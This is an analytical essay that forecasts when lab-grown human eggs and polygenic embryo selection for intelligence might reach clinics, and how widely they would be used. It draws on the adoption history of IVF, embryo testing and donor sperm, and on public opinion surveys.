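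The polygenic score's accuracy would probably decline too, because each round of meiosis separates some of its markers from the nearby variants that affect the trait. Livestock breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and updating their estimates. A laboratory couldn't measure the intelligence of embryos, so it would have to keep using the original score. Selection also discards some useful variants, because DNA passes down in long blocks and a helpful variant surrounded by harmful ones tends to disappear with them.

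The most serious problem may be errors in the chemical marks, which could build up because each round would erase and rewrite the marks. Months of cell culture would also add new mutations. The usual embryo tests look at chromosomes and DNA sequence, so they would miss faulty marks. Landecker and Clark say that over 90% of transfers still end in miscarriage even when the embryos look good, and they want the marks tested as well.

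Speed is less of an obstacle, because if making human eggs takes most of a year, three rounds would take two or three years, compared with about 75 years for three human generations. But the method also needs laboratory-made sperm, because each round fertilises eggs from one embryo with sperm from another. Human stem cells transplanted into mice have reached an early stage of sperm production and some have begun meiosis, but none has matured, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) describes how researchers have examined claims to have made human sperm in the laboratory, and the safety problems that remain. Regulators would presumably also want to see healthy children from ordinary IVG before considering several rounds of it. Iterated selection is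 therefore unlikely to produce many children before the second half of the century.

### Chromosome selection and embryo editing

Two other methods might produce large gains without several laboratory generations. A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a random mixture of them. Chromosome selection would instead assemble an embryo from each parent's better copy of every chromosome. With Herasight's score, this would in theory add about 25 points, and all the DNA would come from the couple. The method remains a proposal, and moving individual chromosomes between cells without damaging them would be difficult.

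Embryo editing is closer to use, but for preventing disease. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the New York startup Origin Genomics is testing its technology for repairing defective genes in cells. Repairing one faulty gene can prevent a serious illness, whereas a large gain in IQ would probably take dozens or hundreds of edits, each with a tiny effect. Editors would also have to know which variants cause differences in IQ. Selection can rely on markers that tend to be inherited with those variants, but editing only the markers would have no effect.

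### Predicted dates so far

Progress in mice made human eggs look closer than they were. Researchers took five years to get from transplanted precursors to complete egg production in a dish with mouse cells, but have taken eight years to get from oogonia-like cells to immature eggs with human cells. In 2021 Conception's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, told supporters that the company might soon make the first proof-of-concept human egg. Two years later it was working with very early primordial germ cells, according to NPR's *Startup aims to make lab-grown human eggs, transforming options for creating families* (2023). It reached immature eggs in 2026, which is progress, but slower than he had hoped.

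Newer estimates mostly point to the 2030s. In 2025 Hayashi thought his team was about seven years from viable human sperm, according to PET's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab*, which implies 2032. Krisiloff's best case was use in clinics within five years, or by about 2030, according to Femtech World's *Lab grown human eggs and sperm still years away*. Paula Amato, a member of the Oregon team, expects its method to take at least a decade to reach a clinical trial.

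Forecasters on Metaculus have kept to similar dates. In March 2025, their median forecast for the first human birth from IVG was September 2032, with a 5% chance that it would not happen before 2050, according to Metaculus' *When will we see the first live birth* (2021). By June 2026, the median had moved six months earlier, to March 2032, so forecasters thought the field was slightly ahead of schedule.

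In November 2025, the median forecast for the first baby from stem cell-derived eggs or sperm was January 2034, according to Metaculus' *When will the first human baby from stem cell-derived gametes be born?* (2019). By June 2026, the median was December 2033, and the middle half of forecasts ran from April 2029 to April 2039. For the first baby selected with a polygenic score from at least 50 eggs collected or made at once, the median was October 2034. Only 38 to 72 people answered each question, and all three questions concern a single baby, which one clinic could produce years before treatment became generally available.

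### What approval would add

A company that made a mature human egg would still have to show that such eggs produce healthy children. The natural next step would be experiments in monkeys, whose reproduction is much closer to ours than mouse reproduction is. Macaques take several years to reach sexual maturity, so showing that the first generation is healthy and fertile could take five years. Some of this work can overlap with the remaining work on human eggs, but only after someone has made IVG work in monkeys. The first human trial would then be small, and regulators would probably want to follow the babies for a few years before allowing wider use.

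The law may cause further delays. The US Food and Drug Administration would judge the safety of IVG, but Landecker and Clark note that it doesn't currently acknowledge receipt of projects that modify the germline, meaning DNA that future generations inherit. It is unclear whether making eggs from unedited stem cells would count as modifying the germline. Amato expects trials of the Oregon method to take place outside the United States for this reason. Testing an egg by fertilising it may also be illegal in places that forbid making embryos for research. Landecker and Clark give California, where Conception has its laboratory, as an example.

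British law prohibits using laboratory-grown eggs or sperm in treatment. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New report identifies key ethical and policy considerations* (2025) announces an overview of the questions that future regulation would need to answer. Safety studies and approval would probably take another five to ten years after the first mature human egg is grown in a laboratory.

### Three dates for clinical use

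Clinical use here means that clinics in at least one country regularly sell treatment with eggs grown from stem cells. The dates below are judgements based on the evidence above.

Clinics have about a one-in-ten chance of offering laboratory-made eggs by 2033, the early date in this forecast. For that to happen, the company Conception or a competitor would need to grow a mature egg by about 2028, find few faults in it, and move quickly to a country with permissive rules. The first births would come around 2031, before long-term monkey studies could finish.

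The middle date is 2040. It assumes that researchers can make a mature egg that can be fertilised by about 2030, and that they have enough animal evidence to start a trial by 2035. The first babies would be three or four years old when a regulator approved wider use. Infertile patients would come first, so fertile couples who wanted a hundred embryos to choose from might have to wait several more years.

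The late date is 2055, with about a one-in-ten chance that clinics still don't offer the treatment by then. The most likely reason would be that nobody can reliably detect or correct errors in the chemical marks. Governments might also ban the method for decades if an early trial badly harmed a child.

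## How fast did IVF, embryo testing and sperm banking spread?

IVF took about 20 years to reach 1% of births in Britain and the United States, and more than 20 more to reach about 3%. Genetic testing of embryos spread much faster among people who were already having IVF. In less than a decade, the share of American IVF cycles that included testing rose from about 5% to about 40%, although doctors still dispute whether the usual test helps most patients. Donor sperm is older and cheaper than either, yet it accounts for only about 0.5% of British births. One American sperm bank offered women free sperm from unusually intelligent men, and 215 children were born as a result in 19 years. These figures suggest that embryo selection could spread quickly among IVF patients but slowly among everyone else.

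### IVF since 1978

The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. The number born worldwide reached 10 to 13 million by 2018 and 13 to 17 million by 2024, according to *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025). An IVF baby is now born every 35 seconds, or about 900,000 a year, which is 0.7% of all births.

The United States had its first IVF baby in 1981, and since 2000 the share of babies born through IVF has doubled about every 14 years. In 2000, IVF and closely related methods produced about 35,000 of the country's 4.06 million babies, or 0.9%, according to government figures cited in *IVF and global birth rates*. The share was 1.5% in 2012, according to BioEdge's *IVF kids now 1.5% of all births in US*. In 2024 it was 2.8%, based on 100,158 IVF babies (ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF*, 2026) out of 3,628,934 births (HealthDay's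 *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024*, 2025).

British clinics produced about 8,700 IVF babies in 2000, or 1.3% of births, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2023* (2025). In 2024 they produced 21,400, or 3.2% of births, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026).

IVF spread faster in Denmark. It accounted for 3.9% of births in 2001, probably the highest share in the world at the time (BioEdge, *1 in 25 Danes born through IVF*). In 2009 Danish clinics produced 3,326 IVF children, about 5% of births (Henningsen, Loft and colleagues, 2013, *Prognosen for børn født efter assisteret reproduktion*). By 2018 the share was about 6.5%.

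Japan has since overtaken Denmark. In 2017, one Japanese newborn in 16.7, or about 6%, came from IVF (Ishihara, Jwa and colleagues, *Assisted reproductive technology in Japan*). By 2023 the share was 11.7%, with 85,048 IVF babies (Katagiri, Jwa and colleagues, 2025, *Assisted Reproductive Technology in Japan*) out of 727,288 births (Inoue, 2026, *Insured Fertility Care in Japan*).

| Country | First IVF birth | Years to 1% of births | Earlier shares | Latest share | Years to latest share |
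| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1981 | about 21 | 0.9% (2000), 1.5% (2012) | 2.8% (2024) | 43 |
| United Kingdom | 1978 | about 20 | 1.3% (2000) | 3.2% (2024) | 46 |
| Denmark | 1983 | under 18 | 3.9% (2001), 5% (2009) | 6.5% (2018) | 35 |
| Japan | 1983 | about 17 | 1.8% (2007), 6.0% (2017) | 11.7% (2023) | 40 |

The number of years IVF took to reach 1% of births is estimated from the nearest available figures. By rougher estimates, IVF accounts for about 5% of births in Israel and about 3% in China. China's first IVF baby was born in 1988, and around 300,000 are now born there each year.

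In France the share rose linearly for more than three decades and reached one baby in 40, according to *One in thirty children in France conceived through assisted reproductive technology*. Extending that trend to 2050 would give a much lower figure than assuming that the American doubling would continue.

Headline figures are often higher because they include artificial insemination, in which a clinic places sperm in the womb. Akopyan (2024) reports that about one in eight Danish children is born after some kind of fertility treatment, and The Star's *More than one in seven newborns in South Korea conceived through infertility* (2026) gives 15.1% for South Korea in 2024. Insemination produces no embryo outside the body, so clinics have no embryo to test. In Denmark in 2009, only 58% of the children born after fertility treatment came from IVF.

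### Why Japan's share is four times America's

The IVF share of births in Japan rose partly because total births fell. Between 2007 and 2023, the number of IVF babies rose 4.3-fold while total births fell by a third, so the share rose 6.5-fold. If births had stayed at their 2007 level, the share in 2023 would have been 7.8% instead of 11.7%. Similarly, the number of South Korean babies born after fertility treatment rose by about 37% between 2019 and 2024, but their share of births rose by 74%. For research, the number of selected children matters as well as their share, and the share can rise quickly while the number grows slowly.

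IVF is also more common among older mothers. In Australia, it accounts for one in 16 babies overall but about one in ten born to mothers over 35, according to Lyne. Women in Japanese IVF clinics are 37.3 years old on average, and women of 40 or over account for 37% of treatment cycles. The average Danish woman now has her first child at 30.4, up from 29 in 2010, as Jyllands-Posten's *På 16 år er der kommet ti procent flere enebørn i Danmark* (2026) reports. American women are about three years younger when they have their first.

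Later childbearing increases demand for IVF but makes embryo selection less effective, because older women produce fewer healthy embryos. Lyne gives a live birth rate of about 30% per cycle at age 35, 15% at 40 and 10% at 42. Japanese clinics also prefer mild hormone treatment, which yields fewer eggs. Japan's IVF share of 11.7% therefore offers less scope for selection than the same share would among younger patients given stronger hormone treatment.

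The effect of price is harder to isolate. Until April 2022, an IVF cycle in Japan usually cost the patient ¥500,000 to ¥800,000. Public insurance then cut this to about ¥200,000. The number of IVF babies rose by 22% between 2021 and 2023, but it had already risen by 16% in 2021 alone, when the government removed the income limit on an older subsidy and clinics were recovering from the pandemic. Inoue cites a survey of clinics that found only 4% more patients after the insurance began, with the clearest increase among those aged 25 to 34, and warns against attributing the whole trend to insurance.

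Japan's share was already 8.6% in 2021, so public insurance cannot explain most of its lead. But even before that insurance, a cycle in Japan cost roughly $4,500 to $7,300 at 2021 exchange rates, far less than the $15,000 to $20,000 that an uninsured cycle often costs in the United States.

IVF's share of births varies widely within the United States. USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* gives 2022 figures of 6.2% in Massachusetts and 5.6% in New Jersey, but less than 1% in some other states. Massachusetts has required insurers to cover IVF since 1987, but it is also a rich state where many women have children late, so insurance probably explains only part of the gap.

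Denmark used to pay for three fresh IVF cycles, according to *Socioeconomic disparities in achieving a live birth after initiating ART treatment*, and since 2024 it has paid for up to six attempts at a first child and six at a second. Israel pays for almost unlimited cycles until a woman has two children. Israelis use more IVF per person than anyone else, but they also have many more children than the Japanese or Danes, so IVF's share of births is near 5%. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) paid for 35% of IVF cycles in 2019 and only 28% in 2024. Most British patients pay for themselves, but IVF still accounts for 3.2% of births.

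### IVF among people who could conceive without it

Almost everyone in these figures needed help to have a baby. Even Britain's growth between 2014 and 2024 came mostly from women without a male partner, who accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in patients. The number of patients in opposite-sex couples rose from about 46,000 to 47,000, while the number in female couples rose from about 1,000 to 2,800 and the number of single patients from 1,100 to 3,700.

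The IVF curve probably overstates how fast fertile couples would adopt embryo selection. An infertile couple may try IVF because the alternative is no child, whereas a fertile couple would have to pay for and undergo injections and egg retrieval, with a real chance of failure, for an expected gain of about 3 IQ points. Fertile couples have not done this on a large scale in any country. The closest precedent is PGT-M, which few couples need.

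In another way, the IVF curve is too pessimistic, because IVF began with almost no clinics or trained staff and took decades to build up both. British clinics performed 6,700 cycles in 1991 and more than 69,000 in 2019, according to HFEA's *IVF cycles surpass 1 million and UK fertility treatment is more successful*. A company that sells a new genetic test can use those clinics from its first day.

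### Embryo testing as an extra

The first babies from genetically tested embryos were born in London in 1990. Their mothers carried diseases that affect almost only boys, so the doctors tested for sex and transferred female embryos. Testing remained rare for many years and probably didn't pass 1% of American IVF cycles until the early 2000s.

Embryo testing then spread quickly in the United States. Clinics tested embryos in about one cycle in 20 around 2012, one in eight in 2014 and two in five by about 2019. The share is probably close to half now. These figures are approximate. They include every kind of PGT and depend on whether one counts all cycles or only those that end in a transfer. Most of the growth came from PGT-A, the test that counts chromosomes.

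If 40% to 50% of American IVF babies now come from tested embryos, those babies make up 1.1% to 1.4% of all US births. Embryo testing thus took about 30 years to reach 1% of births. It spread through a large part of the IVF market in less than ten years, but IVF produced too few babies for testing to become common among all births.

Trials gave little reason for such growth. In a Dutch trial of 408 women aged 35 to 41, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, an early version of the test reduced the live birth rate from 35% to 24%. Laboratories then began taking cells from older embryos and counting all the chromosomes instead of a few. The same journal published a Chinese trial of the newer method in 2021. It included 1,212 women with a good chance of success with IVF. After up to three embryo transfers, 77% of the women with tested embryos had a baby, compared with 82%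 of the others.

The effect of PGT-A seems to depend a good deal on age. Katagiri and colleagues cite a large study of American clinic records in which women under 35 who used PGT-A were 4% less likely to have a baby, while women aged 38 to 40 who used it were 14% more likely to. The women were not randomly assigned to testing, so other differences between them may have affected the result. In the summary of its 2024 opinion, ASRM says that PGT-A use is rising in the United States but its value as a routine test is unclear.

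The mixed results make sense because PGT-A only helps clinics decide which embryos to discard; it cannot improve them. The test is sometimes wrong, because the few cells sampled may differ from the rest of the embryo. A young woman with mostly normal embryos gains little and may lose a good one, while an older woman with mostly abnormal embryos avoids several failed transfers or miscarriages and may succeed before she gives up.

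Testing tends to raise the success rate *per transfer* because clinics no longer transfer embryos that look abnormal. A clinic can accurately report that higher rate even if no more of its patients have a baby. Patients also value fewer miscarriages and a shorter wait, and someone who has already paid $15,000 may readily pay a few thousand more. SART's *Number of Cycles, Deliveries, and Babies* also credits testing with letting more patients transfer one embryo at a time and avoid the dangers of twins. But Japanese clinics were already transferring a single embryo in 85% of frozen cycles in 2019, three years before PGT-A entered ordinary practice there.

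Japan's insurance rules have limited the use of PGT-A. An insured patient may add it only at an approved clinic and for certain reasons, such as repeated miscarriages. A patient who chooses it for any other reason loses coverage for the whole cycle and pays full price for both the IVF and the test. Public funding can therefore make IVF more common while making an optional test much more expensive. In the United States, private payment makes IVF less common but leaves few financial obstacles to adding a test.

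PGT-A is the best precedent for polygenic screening among existing IVF patients. Its history suggests that a test may spread despite doubts about its benefit. But PGT-A was offered as a way to have a healthy pregnancy, which is what patients had come for, and many of their doctors recommended it. Most IVF patients were not looking to select for intelligence, and ASRM tells doctors not to offer polygenic screening for it. Those reasons alone could make uptake of this screening much slower.

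### Donor sperm

Doctors have inseminated women with donor sperm since the 19th century, usually in secret. In 1953 the biologist Jerome Sherman and a colleague showed that frozen sperm could produce healthy babies, and commercial sperm banks opened in the United States in the early 1970s. Many doctors still used fresh sperm, often from medical students, until the HIV epidemic made that dangerous. Frozen sperm was safer because banks could store a sample for six months and test the donor again before releasing it.

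Britain keeps better records of donor sperm than the United States, which does not count births from donor insemination. British clinics have carried out more than 260,000 cycles of donor insemination since 1991. In 2024 the procedure produced about 760 babies, or 0.1% of births, and IVF with donor sperm produced about 2,800 more. Together, the two methods accounted for about 0.5% of British births, 71 years after Sherman's demonstration.

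Most users of donor sperm were once married women with infertile husbands, but since the 1990s clinics have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many infertile men father children. In Britain, 51% of donor insemination patients in 2024 were single and 42% were in female couples. In Denmark, 767 of the 6,429 children born after fertility treatment in 2019 had single mothers, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Fertility failings* (2020).

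Donor sperm has stayed rare even though it is cheap and needs no egg retrieval. Hardly any couple uses it when the man can have children of his own, which is a sign of how much parents want a genetic link to their child. Embryo selection lets both parents keep that link, so the low uptake of donor sperm is a poor reason to expect equally low uptake of selection.

### The Repository for Germinal Choice

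One sperm bank set out to raise intelligence. Its founder, Robert Graham, was a Californian who had made a fortune from shatter-resistant plastic lenses for glasses. He believed welfare programmes were helping the least intelligent people have more children, and he wanted to counteract this by helping the most intelligent have more. The journalist David Plotz, who investigated the bank for Slate in 2001, traces the idea to the geneticist Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate and communist who had tried to interest Stalin in something similar in the 1930s. Muller and Graham later worked together and then fell out, according to OUPblog.

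Graham approached the two dozen or more Nobel laureates who lived in California, and three gave sperm in 1979. When he announced the Repository for Germinal Choice in early 1980, the press called it the "Nobel Prize sperm bank" and the public was hostile. Two of the laureates immediately withdrew. The third, the physicist William Shockley, let his name be used but never donated again, and no child was ever conceived with a laureate's sperm.

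Graham's assistant, Paul Smith, then looked for future laureates instead. He approached young scientists who had won prizes, and searched the campuses of Berkeley and Caltech. He asked about 100 men in four years, and between six and ten agreed. The bank paid them nothing. All its donors were white. A mimeographed catalogue identified each donor by a colour and a number and described his career, health, looks and hobbies. At first Smith and Graham cared only about intelligence, but women kept asking whether a donor was tall, handsome and athletic, so they widened their search. Graham later recruited athletes, artists and businessmen.

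The bank had no intelligence requirement for the women, despite rumours that they had to belong to Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. They did have to be married, because Graham's wife insisted on excluding single women and lesbians. Hundreds applied in the first few years, and Smith remembered turning away only two, both for medical reasons. The sperm was free. It arrived frozen, and the woman or her doctor had to thaw it and insert it on the right day of her cycle. Women often had to repeat this for several months in a row, and many never became pregnant.

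The first child was born in April 1982. About 20 women had given birth by 1984, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s the bank produced 15 to 20 children a year. At its peak, it accounted for about one American birth in 200,000. Graham covered the losses himself, probably several hundred thousand dollars a year, or at least $10,000 per child. He died in 1997, his heirs did not want to continue, and the bank closed in early 1999. Its staff destroyed the remaining sperm. *The Genius Factory* (Plotz, 2005) puts the total at 215 children.

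Nobody knows whether those children were more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Graham had hoped to follow them, but few families answered the survey he sent in the early 1990s. The parents who later spoke to Plotz about their gifted children had chosen to come forward, so they may not have been typical.

The Repository is an imperfect test of demand because it could understate or overstate it. It had very few donors, a terrible reputation and a rule that excluded the single women and female couples who now make up most of the market, so it must have missed many potential customers. But it also charged nothing, and nearly all its clients had infertile husbands and would have needed a donor anyway. Many cared at least as much about health as about intelligence. Four of the first six mothers Plotz interviewed worked in medicine, and one, a doctor, said she had gone to the bank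 to spare her child the illnesses she saw at work.

The bank shows that almost no fertile couples sought out a brilliant donor to have a cleverer child. Couples preferred to have their own children, even though the sperm was free and the expected benefit was substantial. Suppose a donor had an IQ of 145 and that genes inherited in a simple additive way account for between a third and a half of the variation in IQ. Because a child gets half of a donor's DNA, it would gain about 7 to 11 points on average compared with the child of an average donor, more than twice the realistic gain from embryo selection today.

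### Choosing donors by education

The Repository had more influence on its competitors than on the population. According to Plotz, quoted in Econlib (2010), the large commercial banks expanded their donor descriptions from a few lines to dozens of pages and recruited the most gifted men they could find. Before then, a doctor had usually picked the donor. Howley's *The man who marketed sperm* describes the result, an online shop where sperm from a tall research scientist who roasts his own coffee costs $300 plus shipping.

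Choice among donors thus spread much like PGT-A, as an extra for people who were already customers. It cost them little and required no additional medical procedure. British patients have access to the same kind of catalogue, since overseas banks supplied 57% of the country's new sperm donors in 2024, up from 33% in 2014.

This is already a crude form of genetic selection for intelligence. By the same arithmetic as before, a donor with an IQ of 115, which would not be unusual for a successful graduate, adds about 2.5 to 4 points to a child's expected IQ compared with an average man. That is close to the 3 points a couple can realistically expect from choosing among five embryos. Most of the gain comes from the bank's recruitment rather than the customer's choice. If nearly every man in the catalogue has a degree, picking one with a doctorate adds much less. Years of education are also only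 a rough guide to the genes a donor passes on.

Few people need a sperm donor, so the effect on the population is tiny. Even if every donor used in Britain had an IQ of 115, the average IQ of a generation would rise by no more than about 0.02 points.

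## Who uses polygenic screening now, and how many more would?

Probably fewer than 2,000 American births a year follow polygenic screening, and only some of the parents rank their embryos on predicted intelligence. This estimate is rough because there are no official statistics. In surveys, 38% of Americans say they would probably test embryos to improve a child's educational prospects if they were already having IVF and the test were free. About 30% say they would consider starting IVF just to screen embryos. Actual use is likely to be lower than the first figure and far lower than the second.

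### Who sells it and what it costs

According to *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026), Genomic Prediction started selling the first polygenic embryo test in 2019. Orchid followed in 2023 with a test that reads the embryo's whole genome, so it can also find new mutations that neither parent carries (Astral Codex Ten). Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid calculates only health risks.

*New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo) lists two other sellers, Herasight and Nucleus, that also predict intelligence. Nucleus has advertised most prominently. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the company ran New York subway advertisements with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby." *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Nucleus was still predicting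 intelligence in December 2026, along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for five. An IVF cycle starts at around $15,000, so a couple who did not otherwise need IVF would pay at least $27,500 to have five embryos screened. Nucleus sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000. D'Agostino gives all these prices.

### How many people have used it

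American fertility statistics do not separate polygenic screening from other embryo tests, and the companies that sell it have not published audited numbers of customers, embryos or births. The best independent clue is the report in Fast Company's *The Baby Blueprint* (2026) that almost all genetic testing in IVF looks only for chromosomal abnormalities.

Roughly 40,000 American babies a year come from tested embryos. If "almost all" means at least 95%, polygenic screening accounts for at most about 2,000 of them, or one American birth in 1,800. The true number could easily be a few hundred.

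The companies' own statements add little. Nucleus says that clinics across the United States and abroad already use its tests, which could mean dozens of patients or thousands. In undercover video made public in October 2024, staff of Heliospect (now Herasight) quoted prices of up to $50,000 for testing 100 embryos and said they had worked with more than a dozen couples. That was before the company's public launch, so the number of couples is probably much higher now.

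There is no reliable figure for how many customers rank embryos on cognition. It can't be all of them, because Orchid's customers don't receive a prediction of intelligence and many of the others care mainly about disease. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (2026), one user, the LessWrong writer Metacelsus, describes ranking embryos by a health score that combines the predicted risks of many diseases. Metacelsus wants to give less weight to heart disease, because treatment will probably have improved by the time a child born in 2027 reaches middle age.

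A few enthusiasts go much further than ordinary patients. Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, had created 16 embryos and planned more rounds of IVF, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*. People this committed have more embryos to choose from, but their choices are a poor guide to what other couples would do.

### Opinion before and after the first IVF baby

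People who expect embryo selection to become popular often point to the history of IVF. In 1969, nine years before the first IVF birth, 18% of Americans said they would use IVF if infertile. In 1978, just after the birth, 53% said so. Both figures come from Bostrom's slides *Genetic Interventions*, which credit the first poll to Harris and the second to Gallup.

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) give the same account in the journal *Science*, but say that over 60% of Americans supported IVF in 1978 and attribute both polls to Harris. If the polls did come from different pollsters, differences in wording may explain part of the rise but are unlikely to explain all of it. When Meyer and colleagues asked in 2022, only 6% of Americans called IVF morally wrong.

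Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2014 that people may oppose a reproductive technology in advance but quickly accept it once they can use it. In a 2004 poll of Americans, only 28% approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, while 68% approved of selecting them to avoid a fatal childhood disease and 58% to avoid cancer in adulthood.

The history of IVF is better evidence about opinion than about behaviour. Most Americans approved of IVF by 1978, but it didn't reach 1% of US births until about 2002. Infertile couples also had a much stronger reason to change their minds about IVF than fertile couples now have to change theirs about polygenic screening.

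### What Americans say now

Three more recent surveys asked specifically about polygenic screening, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Meyer and colleagues preregistered their survey and ran it in January 2022. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people for *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the third survey in August 2026, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute summarises it in *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

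| Published | Situation | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Already having IVF | At least slightly interested in polygenic screening | 82% |
| 2026 | Already having IVF | Would test embryos for low IQ | 65% |
| 2023 | Already having IVF, test free and safe | More likely than not to test for educational prospects | 38% |
| 2024 | No particular situation | Approve of screening for intelligence | 37% |
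| 2024 | Wanting a child | Would probably or definitely consider IVF in order to screen | 30% |

Meyer and colleagues described the benefit most realistically. They told people that testing embryos would raise a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 American colleges from 3% to 5%. If admission depended only on IQ, that would take a gain of about 3.5 points, close to what parents can realistically expect from choosing among five embryos. People put their chance of using the test at 43% on average. When the same benefit was attributed to a course preparing teenagers for the SAT, an American college admissions test, the average was 69%.

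The researchers also told half the participants that 90% of people like them used the service, and the other half that only 10% did. The higher figure raised average willingness to use embryo testing by 5 percentage points. That is a small effect if opinion follows other people's behaviour, though reading a number in a survey is very different from having friends who have had children through embryo selection.

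Support may also weaken when people consider the drawbacks. Furrer and colleagues gave a separate group of 192 people a list of 13 possible problems, including false expectations and eugenics. Approval was 43% among the half who saw the list before giving their opinions and 71% among the half who saw it afterwards. Most of the difference was in the share who were undecided, as disapproval was only slightly higher among those who saw the list first (14% versus 10%). Capalbo and colleagues likewise warn that high approval in such surveys may reflect a first impression of the general idea. Given ASRM's advice to clinics, an American patient who asks a doctor about screening for intelligence may well hear about some of the listed problems.

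Awad's team asked 735 Americans which predictions they would want, and showed another 732 Americans predictions for pairs of embryos and asked them to choose. The first group was less keen to ask about low IQ than about heart disease. But in the second group, a raised chance of low IQ made people 32 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, compared with 40 points for heart disease. Even parents who would not request an IQ prediction might therefore use one that came with their health results. Nucleus already presents predictions this way. D'Agostino describes a sample report in its app that lists "IQ: +2 points" alongside height and eye colour.

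The 65% in the table comes from a question about avoiding low IQ. Earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ, and Awad's team thinks this may explain much of the difference in results. Avoiding low IQ also produces a smaller gain. Before accounting for failed transfers, choosing the top of five embryos with Herasight's score adds 5.5 points, while rejecting only the lowest and choosing at random among the other four adds 1.4.

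Approval of selecting for intelligence rose from 28% in the 2004 poll to 37% in Furrer's survey, though the questions were not identical. Opinion has not yet changed as it did for IVF, but both surveys came before companies began selling intelligence predictions widely in 2025. Of the three surveys, only Awad's came after that, and its different wording makes the trend hard to judge.

### Other countries and richer parents

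Singaporeans are more willing than Americans to use embryo selection. Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, put Meyer's questions to members of a Singaporean research panel in October 2023. Of the 458 people asked about embryo selection, 58% said they were more likely than not to use it, compared with 38% in the United States. The real gap may be slightly larger, because all the Singaporeans were told that only 10% of people used the service. The researchers suggest that the importance of education in Singaporean culture explains the difference. Within Singapore, average willingness was 40% among Indians, 57% among Chinese and 70% among Malays.

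Awad's team repeated its study with 623 adults in China and found the same pattern, with slightly stronger reactions to the predictions. Evidence from most other countries is older and concerns gene editing. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2016 survey covering 185 countries in which only 18% agreed with editing genes for intelligence. Embryo selection would probably get more support, since both Americans and Singaporeans prefer it to editing.

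The people who can afford selection now seem to be the most interested. In Singapore, average willingness was 65% in households earning at least S$10,000 a month and 54% in poorer ones. In Meyer's survey, it was 48% among Americans with a degree and 40% among those without. The 2004 poll found the opposite, with support about 10 points lower among the richest Americans than among the poorest. That poll asked whether selection was acceptable rather than whether people would use it, so opinions may not have changed. But if richer and better-educated parents have changed their minds, early sales could grow faster than general opinion suggests.

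### The comparison with Down syndrome testing

In the 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence*, one participant countered the IVF argument with the example of prenatal testing for Down syndrome. The test is fairly simple and the condition is serious, but many Americans decline testing, often because they would not end a pregnancy whatever the result. Selective abortion has reduced the number of American babies born with Down syndrome by roughly a third. If many people refuse an easy test for a serious condition, we should expect few to go through IVF for a modest gain in intelligence.

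The participant thought parents' motives made the comparison even less favorable to embryo selection. Parents who end a pregnancy after a Down syndrome diagnosis often fear what raising the child would demand of them. Few parents have similar fears about a child who might be three IQ points less intelligent. The benefit of those points is uncertain, decades away, and goes more to the child and society than to the parents. Women also have to go through the injections and egg retrieval, and in the 2004 poll they were less likely than men to approve of selecting for strength or intelligence (about 23% versus 33%). The participant expected selection to be at most an addition to existing IVF, unless it could produce something as dramatic as a "genius factory."

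Another member of the group pointed out that a young woman can skip the test for Down syndrome and almost certainly lose nothing, because her chance of having a baby with the condition is only about one in 1,000. Selection for intelligence, by contrast, offers every couple with several embryos an expected gain. It also avoids abortion, although people who object to discarding embryos may not find it any more acceptable.

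Denmark has offered free Down syndrome screening to all pregnant women since 2004. More than nine in ten accept, and nearly all who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. Low American uptake therefore doesn't show how people everywhere respond to a genetic test. American uptake probably depends a good deal on attitudes to abortion and on how doctors offer the test.

The Danish case suggests that uptake could be high among people already having IVF if clinics offered polygenic screening routinely and cheaply. It is much weaker evidence that fertile couples would start IVF, because Danish women only have to accept a blood test and a scan while already pregnant.

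### From saying yes to doing it

People often overestimate how likely they are to take a genetic test. Before there was a predictive test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually begins in middle age, well over half of the people at risk told researchers they would take one. Once it became available, fewer than one in five did in most countries. The comparison with embryo screening is imperfect, because a bad Huntington's result gives a person years of dread and no cure, while parents can respond to a low embryo score by choosing another embryo. PGT-A, which spread quickly despite doubts about its value, is a better guide to what IVF patients do when a clinic recommends an extra test.

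Price will also put off many people who say yes. Meyer's 38% figure is for a free test. Furrer and colleagues asked people interested in polygenic screening how much they would pay for it if someone else covered the IVF. The median answer was $1,000, less than half of what Orchid charges to screen one embryo. The average was higher, at $3,240, because a few people would pay far more.

Perhaps a tenth to a quarter of American IVF patients would rank embryos on intelligence if their own clinic offered it for about $1,000. The upper end assumes that two-thirds of those who say they would probably do it follow through. The share is much smaller at today's higher prices and while most doctors are advised against it.

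The surveys are least useful for predicting what fertile couples would do. The 30% who said they would consider starting IVF were asked about polygenic screening in general, which most people want mainly for health, and the question did not mention a price. About 69% of Furrer's respondents had no interest in having children, or more children, so they did not expect to face the decision. Saying you would consider IVF is also a weak commitment. If 30% of Americans who now conceive without IVF used it, they would have more than a million IVF babies a year, over ten times the current number.

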